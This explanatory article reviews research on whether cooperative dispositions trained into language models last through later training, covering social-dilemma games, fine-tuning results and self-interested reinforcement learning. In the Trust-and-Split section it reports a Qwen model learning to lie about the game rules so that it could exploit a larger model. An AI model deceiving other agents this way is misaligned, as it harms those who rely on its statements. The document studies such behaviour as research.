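# Do trained cooperative dispositions last as well as strategic skills?

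## What is a cooperative disposition, and how does it differ from a strategic skill?

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to choose actions that benefit everyone involved, even when a selfish action would bring a larger immediate gain. A strategic skill is competence in dealing with others, such as predicting an opponent's move, negotiating, persuading, or working out the best reply to a rival's plan. A person can have either without the other; a skilled negotiator, for example, may be ruthless. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire both through training, and developers usually keep training a model long after they first build it. It is an open question whether the disposition survives that further training as well as the skill does.

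### How developers train a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes training in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet, and learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into a product. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. The reward may follow human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

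Developers keep fine-tuning models after release to fix problems and bring them up to date, because repeating the pretraining would cost far more. A model that learned to cooperate in one round of training may therefore go through several later rounds that have nothing to do with cooperation.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Many researchers call skills "capabilities" and dispositions "propensities". For example, a model may be able to deceive but seldom do it, as Cecilia Elena Tilli notes in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of systemic risk, according to *The EU's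 General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

The difference also has a mathematical form. Tests of skill often rest on a formula from educational testing, which gives the probability that a test taker succeeds at a task:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's level of skill, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises with skill, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. More skill always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that dispositions do not work this way, since too much of one can do as much harm as too little. They multiply two such curves:

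P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the disposition, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the system does well, and A scales the peak to 1. Their example is risk aversion. An agent can choose a certain $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but an agent that is too timid or too reckless won't choose it. If u goes to infinity, the disposition can never be too strong, and the formula reduces to the one for skill.

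Cooperation has an upper limit of this sort, as the games below show. It also involves more than one trait. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) list cooperativeness, competitiveness and altruism as separate dispositions, and note that an agent can be both highly cooperative and highly competitive, like a good player in a team sport. Their test questions are still new. When a second language model judged what range of disposition strength each question called for, its answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. This checked the questions, not how cooperative any model is.

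### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most experiments on cooperation use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

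| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. It earns 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So two players who both follow this reasoning end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

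The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each and may put any number into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half a coin for each coin they put in. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with 20 coins. If one player keeps their 10 coins while the other three contribute everything, that player finishes with 25 and the contributors with 15. If nobody contributes, each is left with 10. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) sets both games in moral stories, such as one about whether to break a contract.

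When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing from those who do not. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tennant and colleagues express a related norm as a rule against defecting on a cooperator. An unconditional altruist cooperates whatever the other player does.

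An agent is exploitable to the extent that an opponent can gain at its expense by defecting. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who cooperates throughout against an altruist, who always cooperates, earns 30 points. An opponent who defects throughout earns 40, and the altruist earns nothing. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns only 13 points, with 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The opponent's best option is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, for 31 points. Compared with cooperating throughout, defection therefore gains an opponent at most 10 points against the altruist and 1 point against tit-for-tat. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit.

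### Where the distinction blurs

Tit-for-tat is easy to play in the prisoner's dilemma because each player can see what the other did. In most real dealings, an agent needs skill to notice that somebody has defected and to find a response that hurts the defector enough to matter.

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control territories and armies, and each year a player scores the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of its military units. Disarming therefore raises a player's score but invites attack. The researchers proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, disarming in the first year can be stable, but only if the other players can act together to punish anyone who rearms. They also proved that disarming earlier on this board generally leaves everyone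 better off. Waiting until the last year is less demanding but gives the players lower scores.

The language models of the time managed the peaceful part of this. GPT-4, playing against copies of itself, earned the highest collective score of the models tested. The researchers then added an exploiter, a player that behaved like the others until they had largely disarmed (or three years had passed), switched to a program trained for conquest, and disarmed again near the end to collect its points. A single exploiter was able to profit. The other agents kept disarming beside an openly aggressive neighbour and kept attributing peaceful motives to it. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the ability to punish defectors. They may be right, but we can't tell from the game whether the agents failed to recognise aggression or recognised it and were disinclined to fight back, and the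 researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters.

A lack of strategic skill can also be mistaken for a cooperative disposition. Tilli warns that a model may cooperate out of strategic incompetence, because it fails to identify defection as the better move. Such a model would appear cooperative in a test but might stop cooperating once it became better at the game. An observer would then wrongly conclude that it had lost a cooperative disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make a similar criticism of propensity tests in general, which often fail to separate propensity from capability when some situations are harder than others.

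The distinction is still useful. It makes sense to speak of a disposition when a model has the skill to defect and still cooperates. However, a good cooperative disposition also requires some skill.

### The claim and the reason for it

The claim under examination can be set out as an argument:

1. Training a model to be cooperative adds few dangerous skills.
2. Further training easily undoes the cooperative disposition.
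3. Strategic skills persist through further training and spread to other models.
4. Therefore work on cooperative dispositions is low-risk but short-lived.

The claim of low risk depends only on the first premise, and the claim of short life only on the second. The third is needed for the contrast with skills, because if skills fade just as fast, dispositions have no special weakness and the problem is with training in general. Each premise can fail without the others. Conditional cooperation casts some doubt on the first, because a developer who wants a model that nobody can exploit may have to teach it to detect and punish defection.

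People care about this argument because of an older idea. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should try to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a principle for funders and regulators. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin applied it to cooperation at the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022). They worried that many of the skills cooperation needs are dual-use, meaning they serve harmful ends equally well. An agent that understands others can also manipulate them, and one that can bind itself to a peace agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Differential progress here means advancing the abilities that reliably help everyone ahead of those that can be turned against others.

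Beneficial skills are hard to develop separately from harmful ones. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperation, so an agent that learns to cooperate under such pressure may also learn coercion. They suggest some abilities that might favour cooperation, such as making contracts that bind several parties or sending messages that use no resources and that the listener can ignore. The Cooperative AI Foundation's companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, still asks how far anyone can develop the beneficial skills separately.

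Dispositions seem to avoid this difficulty, because a tendency to keep promises does not in itself give a model any new power to threaten. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains an early proposal of this kind, for agents with "cooperative dispositions" such as helping strangers and returning help, provided that the work does not also improve general capabilities too much. Whether such work is worth doing depends partly on how long its results last.

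### What it means for a disposition to last

The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund studies of how robust cooperative propensities are to further optimisation pressure, meaning any later process that adjusts a model towards some goal. "Robust" can mean several things, and a disposition may pass one test of durability and fail another.

- **Incidental further training.** A developer fine-tunes the model for another purpose, say to write better code, and nobody intends to change how it treats others.
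- **Deliberate removal.** Somebody trains the model to stop cooperating. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall them after release.
- **New contexts.** The model stays the same and the situation changes. Tilli observes that the framing of a game, quite apart from its payoffs, heavily influences how current models play, and that some behave differently when they recognise a test.
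- **Replacement by the next model.** A developer pretrains a new model, and the disposition survives only if it arises again or somebody puts it back. Tilli expects the propensities of today's models to come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and to tell little about future agents trained for other purposes.

For the tests that involve further training of the same model, a simple measure is retention, the share of a trained change that is left afterwards:

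retention = (after − baseline) / (installed − baseline)

"Baseline" is the score before the training in question, "installed" is the score just after it, and "after" is the score once the later training is done. In an invented example, a model cooperates in 30% of games at baseline, 90% after cooperation training, and 45% after further training on something else. Retention is (45 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 25%. The same model's score on a test of strategy goes from 40 to 80 and then to 76, so retention is (76 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 90%. Zero retention means the model returned to its baseline, and negative retention means it fell below it.

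The comparison is fair only if the disposition and the skill went through the same later training. Suppose the 25% came from a model later trained on games that reward defection, and the 90% from a model later trained to answer customers' questions. The gap would then reflect the difference in later training, and might vanish if the two kinds of training were swapped. Even the same later training can favour one over the other. For example, rewarding a model for winning games penalises cooperation but gives the model practice in strategy. A fairer test would use later training unrelated to either, or put the same effort into removing each.

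Practice of that kind can also inflate the retention figure for skill. If a second copy of the model went through the later round without the earlier strategy training, and its score still rose from 40 to 60, the first model's lead over it would be 16 points. That is 40% of the original 40-point advantage, not 90%.

The cooperation score needs similar care because a higher score is not always better. If half the opponents in the invented test are habitual defectors, a model that cooperates 90% of the time with everyone scores 90. If it later learns to stop cooperating with the defectors but still cooperates 90% of the time with the rest, it scores 45. By the formula, it has lost three quarters of its cooperative disposition, but it has actually changed from a near-altruist into a conditional cooperator. An experimenter can detect this change only by scoring the games against cooperators and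 defectors separately.

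## How much training does it take to make a model cooperate, or to reverse it?

In most published experiments, a few hundred to a few thousand examples were enough to change how a model plays social dilemmas, a small number compared with the billions used in pretraining. The same amount of training can make a model selfish, and researchers have also retrained a selfish model to cooperate. How far the new behaviour extends beyond the training game varies a good deal.

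### Rewarding a model for cooperating

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open-weight model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each prompt, they gave the model the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asked it to choose the move that would bring the highest score by answering "action1" or "action2". These neutral labels made it harder for the model to repeat textbook answers about the game.

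Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model according to a reward. If p is the number of points the model earns in a round and q is the number its opponent earns, the main rewards were:

- **Selfish:** R = p
- **Deontological:** R = −3 if the model defects on an opponent whose previous move was to cooperate, and R = 0 otherwise
- **Utilitarian:** R = p + q
- **Combined:** R = p − 3 if the model defects on an opponent whose previous move was to cooperate, and R = p otherwise

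Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism judges it by the total welfare it produces. Any answer other than the two labels earned −6 under every reward. Training ran for 1,000 episodes. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, each episode had five moves, so a model learned from about 5,000 decisions. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

The model trained with the selfish reward defected almost every time. The experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also produced exploitative agents, using a larger model. The deontological reward trained a model that almost never defected on a cooperator, and the utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat.

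The two moral rewards produce different dispositions. The two players earn a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating is therefore worth 2 points more than defecting whatever the opponent does, so the model has no incentive to defect against a defector. In later tests against an opponent that moved at random, the utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of previous moves. It did so even in a game that pays both players 4 points for defecting and 1 for cooperating, where its own reward favoured defection. This is close to unconditional altruism, which any opponent could exploit.

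The deontological reward gives 0 for either move against a defector. In training, the model mostly cooperated anyway. In the tests, it behaved like a conditional cooperator, mostly defecting after a defection and cooperating after cooperation. The combined reward directly rewards this behaviour by making cooperation worth 2 points more after the opponent has cooperated and defection worth 1 point more after the opponent has defected. The model trained on the combined reward avoided defecting on cooperators, and overall it cooperated and defected about equally often.

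### Retraining a selfish model

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. Both moral rewards made the models less selfish, but these models still cooperated less than those trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. Because they had only half as much moral training, we can't tell whether the earlier selfish training limited their cooperation or the moral training was too short.

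The switch to the utilitarian reward went less smoothly, with large swings in the reward the model earned. The researchers suspect that models learn the utilitarian strategy more slowly even without a switch. When tested, both retrained models played much like models trained only on moral rewards.

The selfish phase may still have had a lasting effect. When prompts mentioned a game and the opponent's last move but gave no payoffs, the model retrained on the deontological reward tended to answer defection with defection, as the selfish model did. The model trained only on the deontological reward tended to return cooperation. This is weak evidence, because a conditional cooperator would also answer defection with defection.

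Further training can therefore reverse selfish dispositions too, at least in a small model and within a few thousand decisions. If it can undo both selfish and cooperative dispositions, then cooperation is not uniquely fragile. Comparing how quickly each can be reversed would also require training a model with moral rewards first and selfish rewards second, which Tennant and colleagues did not do.

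### The same method can produce either disposition

The economists and computer scientists Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made two opposite agents from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used supervised fine-tuning with 400 worked examples for each agent. One agent was self-interested. The other was partly Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A single formula defines both:

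U = (1 − κ) · (expected payoff against typical opponents) + κ · (expected payoff if the opponent used the same strategy)

The self-interested agent has κ = 0 and the Kantian agent has κ = 0.5. The researchers computed the best strategy under each setting for hundreds of payoff tables and wrote out the reasoning step by step for the model to imitate.

The training game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 75, while a lone defector gets 90 and the victim 10. A second player who defects on a cooperator gains 15 points. But if both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, and were equally likely to have either role, each would average 50. If they returned cooperation instead, each would get 75, so the Kantian agent cooperates. If mutual cooperation paid only 45, the agent would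 defect, because 50 is more than 45.

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six payoff tables for this game and six for the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest money and the other decides whether to return some of the proceeds.

| | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns the other player's cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
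| Invests in the trust game | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |

Training on 400 examples was enough to cut the rate at which GPT-4o returned cooperation from 98% to zero. The Kantian training did not raise cooperation, because GPT-4o was already close to the maximum, but it made the model more responsive to payoffs. The Kantian agent returned cooperation every time in five of the six payoff tables, but only 32% of the time in the sixth, which pays 45 for mutual cooperation. The small drop in its overall score therefore comes from the responsiveness to payoffs that its training had encouraged.

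Despite the zero, the self-interested agent did not always act in its own interest. In the trust game, the second player always earns more by keeping the money, yet this agent returned some of it 55% of the time. It also cooperated whenever it moved first, even when defecting was the better choice given what it said it expected the opponent to do. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many cases in which cooperating first was correct.

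Instructions alone did much less. When the researchers told the untrained GPT-4o to be self-interested, it went on cooperating at a high rate.

Lu and colleagues also had the agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, where cooperation between sellers is collusion and harms their customers. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, is 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Each agent was paired with a copy of itself. The prices below are averages over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

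| | Instructions stressing long-run profit | Instructions mentioning the benefits of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The untrained model, which had been the most cooperative in the games, also set prices closest to the monopoly level. The Kantian agent colluded least, and its prices changed least between the two sets of instructions. These results come from only three runs per condition, but they suggest that training for more principled cooperation can reduce harmful cooperation. When the researchers paired a Kantian seller with a self-interested one under the long-run profit instructions, both charged more than two Kantian sellers did (1.68 and 1.66).

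### How far the training carries over

A disposition should show up in situations that the training did not include. The best evidence among language models playing games comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*. They had found that cooperation often declines when players can see more of their past rounds, and suspected that the models' reasoning focused on old defections instead of the future. To test this, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning selected from what other models had written in the public goods game. They used low-rank adaptation, which reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

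They then tested the model on the public goods game and on three games it had not trained on. One was the traveller's dilemma, in which each player claims a sum of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense, so that each wants to undercut the other. With the last 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose in all four games:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (trained) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
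| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

Cooperation in the traveller's dilemma was less stable than this suggests. With 5, 20 or 40 rounds visible, cooperation gave way to undercutting in 12% to 25% of runs.

Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. It's therefore unclear whether the model learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate. Every player was also a copy of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a defector.

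In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on reasoning and dialogue from 10,000 simulated games. In each game, two teams repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the members of each team discussed and voted on every move. In scenarios not used in training, teams of five unmodified models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained model raised this to 62.2%, partly because trained members could persuade the others, and using more trained models raised it to as much as 95.6%.

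The trained model also did well in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents must trade two foods to survive. Although the researchers instructed all the agents to be exploitative, populations of trained models completed 91.5% of their trades, against 21.6% for unmodified ones, and far fewer of them starved. Here too, the trained agents met only each other. The researchers had removed examples with retaliatory reasoning from the training data, so the training may have favoured cooperation that a real exploiter could take advantage of.

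The choice of training game also matters. The 2026 paper *Pedagogical Games* describes models trained with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games. The training reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%, but only when the models trained on repeated public goods games rather than two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the environment also had to suit the model's ability. Perhaps a model can do well in a two-player game by learning to respond to a particular opponent's last move, which is of little use elsewhere, while a public goods game requires it to consider a group.

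Models can also learn the wrong lesson from games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had models play a sequence of increasingly complex games, beginning with very short prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, another model summarized the strategic lessons, and the researchers added the summary to the next prompt. In the last game, a ten-round public goods game with punishment, these players earned 27.4% less than players who had started with that game. They had concluded from the short games that cooperation was futile. When the researchers replaced the strategic lessons with bland advice, players who went through the same sequence earned more than those who had skipped it. The researchers didn't change the models' parameters, so the experiment shows how a bad lesson spreads from game to game, but not whether fine-tuning would make the lesson last.

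The results from the smallest model are the most doubtful. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games are too similar to prove that a moral principle carried over. Tennant and colleagues' own checks support this objection. When they swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse, because each kept choosing its usual label. With new labels, the strategies did carry over to other games. But when they reversed the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table, the selfish model chose cooperation about as often as it had previously chosen defection, so it may have learned the position of an answer as much as a value. When asked whether to clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to do it alone, the models chose more randomly, though they still leaned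 in the direction of their training.

Memorising an answer label is less likely to explain the Mistral results, because the trained model chose the cooperative answer both in the public goods game, where it was the first option, and in the traveller's dilemma, where it was the last.

### Effects on other skills

If training for cooperation also made models more capable in general, it would be harder to call the work low-risk. So far there is little sign of this. Liu and colleagues found that after training, Mistral-7B's score went from 33.0% to 35.4% on a test of school mathematics and from 48.9% to 48.2% on general knowledge. Its scores on two programming tests fell by 0.6 points or less, but it had scored only 2.4% on one of them before training, so that result is weak evidence.

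Lu and colleagues found that factual accuracy barely changed in their fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The model became more resistant to prompts designed to get around its safeguards and did better on a test of social bias. Tennant and colleagues included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common way to protect other abilities, but published no scores for those abilities.

These tests show that the training did little damage and brought no large general gain. They do not measure strategic skills such as persuasion, deception or predicting an opponent, which matter most to the claim of low risk. Hsing and colleagues deliberately included persuasive dialogue in their training data, so they trained a strategic skill along with the cooperative disposition.

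### The missing second round of training

None of these experiments trains a model to cooperate, continues training it on an unrelated task, and then measures how much cooperation is left. Lu and colleagues call the changes in their agents "persistent", but they mean that the agents behaved consistently across games, prompts and moral dilemmas. For example, the Kantian agent was about equally willing to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives whether a relative or a colleague was riding in it.

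The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could train both the cooperative Mistral-7B and the original model on a few thousand programming problems, then have them play the four games again.

The closest substitute is to follow models through training their developers did for other reasons. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open-weight model families after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. When they could see the previous 40 rounds, models from both later stages cooperated less on average than the pretrained models in all six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation rates were about 54% after pretraining, 14% after supervised fine-tuning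 and 10% after the third stage.

The pretrained models may not have understood the game, so the fall from 54% may not reflect the loss of a cooperative disposition. They cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, and that rate was close to 50%, as it would be if they were choosing at random. This explanation works less well for a game in which one volunteer must give something up to benefit everyone. There the pretrained models volunteered between 70% and 81% of the time, less often the more they had to give up, and the later models still volunteered much less.

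Later training does not always reduce cooperation. The researchers tested seven stages of one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, and found that a late round of reinforcement learning for following instructions made the model more cooperative again. The comparison begins with pretrained models that had not yet been trained to cooperate, so it shows how ordinary post-training shifts cooperation but does not measure how well trained cooperation lasts.

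## What happens to cooperation when a model is trained to maximise its own reward?

When two language models play a social dilemma repeatedly and each learns only from its own score, they usually end up defecting, even though both would score more by cooperating. This results more from how they learn than from the game itself. Changing the learning method can produce conditional cooperators instead, though not in every run.

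The fullest study of this in language models is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues. They tested ordinary self-interested training in three games and then tried to fix it.

### Three games

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma repeated for ten rounds. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. Like Tennant and colleagues, the researchers used neutral labels for the moves.

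In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. A hat, for example, is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player. Both players can see all the values, and they always value at least one kind of item differently. Each player then claims a number of each item. If the claims add up to more than the supply, the players get shares in proportion to their claims. Their combined score is highest when they leave each item to whoever values it more, but each player gains by claiming everything.

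The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then makes a claim. Both hands and both claims become public before the next round, so a player can find out that the other lied.

If both players in Trust-and-Split are honest and leave the coins to the one with the winning hand, who values them more, that player earns 100 points in the round and the other earns nothing. Each player gets the winning hand equally often, so both average 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, which earns one player 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5.

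### Training each agent on its own score

In the standard method, a model plays many games against a copy of itself. For each move, the training program adds up the points the agent earned from that round to the end of the game, giving later rounds less weight. It then subtracts the average from other games with the same starting conditions to get the move's advantage. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The calculation does not include the other agent's points.

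Piche and colleagues applied this method to small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average score began above the score for mutual defection and drifted down towards it. The models also ended up playing greedily in the other two games, where they had cooperated less. The Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy level before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to playing greedily. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

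A separate group got the same result with the payoffs used earlier, in which a lone defector earns 4 points. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, rewarding each for its own score. In all five runs, both ended up earning 1 point per round, the payoff for mutual defection.

Self-interested training can also teach a strategic skill. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B. This opponent was a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and it did not learn during the experiment. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap in their scores kept growing. It sometimes misstated the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would say that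 scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one published example, it reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider that the other player might be lying.

The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150 steps, although the researchers could afford only one run. Both opponents were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence of how easily the method would fool a current model.

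These experiments fit the claim that cooperation is easy to lose while strategic skill grows. But they do not compare durability fairly, because training rewarded both the loss of cooperation and the growth in skill.

### When cooperation is the selfish choice

One might conclude that the models simply discovered that defection pays. In a repeated game it often doesn't, because the other player can respond.

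Take the payoffs 4, 3 and 1, for defecting on a cooperator, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. If δ is 0.9, a point next round counts as 0.9 and a point in the round after that as 0.81. The two options are then worth:

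- **Cooperating for ever:** 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)
- **Defecting now and from then on:** 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/3. In general, with T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the condition is:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

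| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 13 |

In Piche and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, so the threshold is 1/2. They trained with a discount factor of 0.9, well above that threshold. Their games had a fixed length of ten rounds, and a player who knows which round is last has reason to defect in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. But this doesn't seem to explain the greedy play, because they found no difference when they made the length random.

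The incentive to cooperate was even stronger in Trust-and-Split. For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of both players' scores, much like Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward. These agents became unconditional cooperators. The researchers then paired them with greedy agents trained on their own scores:

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | Points per round |
|---|---|
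| Two unconditional cooperators | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each |
| An unconditional cooperator and a greedy agent | 17.5 for the cooperator, 50.6 for the greedy agent |

The greedy agent earned 0.7 points more than a cooperator earns from another cooperator, but the cooperator it exploited lost 32.4 points. If we treat these averages as the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 0.7 / 23.1, or about 0.03, so almost any concern for the future would make it worth cooperating with an agent that punishes defection. An unconditional cooperator never punishes defection, and it is worse off than if it had been greedy too. The same thing happened in Split No-Comm, where an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 points and the defector earned 141.7.

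### Why two learners can still end up defecting

The calculation above assumes an opponent who punishes defection. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating only loses points, so mutual defection is stable too. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) list three stable outcomes for a simple learner that plays against itself and remembers one round. It can always defect, play grim trigger, or play Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The outcome depends on where the learner starts and how it learns.

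Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that small agents defected with high probability when they started from random behaviour and learned independently. They point out that such a learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment, although the other agent is also learning.

Suppose two players each cooperate 80% of the time, regardless of what happened before. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 3.4, so training makes both players defect more. Once they cooperate only 10% of the time, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting earns 1.3. Defecting still earns 1 point more, but each player's average score has fallen from 2.6 to 1.2. Each training step improved a player's score against the opponent's current behaviour, but the combined changes left both players worse off.

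Cooperating increases a player's total reward only if it changes what the opponent does next. In this game, a player gets 3 more points when the opponent cooperates, whichever move the player makes. Suppose the opponent responds only to the last move, and that cooperating now raises the chance of cooperation in return by d. The player loses 1 point now and gains an expected 3δd, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, d must be at least 0.37 for the player to break even. Against tit-for-tat, d is 1, so δ must be at least 1/3, the same threshold as before. If neither player has learned to reciprocate, neither gains by cooperating.

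Self-interested learners sometimes move from mutual defection to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each move. They proved that a learner playing against itself can go from always defecting to Pavlov if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. Mutual defection keeps yielding less than the learner estimated, so it lowers its estimate for defecting until cooperating looks better.

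Whether networks learn to cooperate also depends on their opponents in training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks to maximise their own scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or gave the networks their opponent's identity.

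Weis and colleagues argue that self-interested agents can come to cooperate through mutual extortion. An agent that meets many unknown opponents has to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. This makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can use rewards and punishments to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that have both learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Nobody has yet shown that this works for language models, but it suggests that self-interest does not inevitably lead to greedy play.

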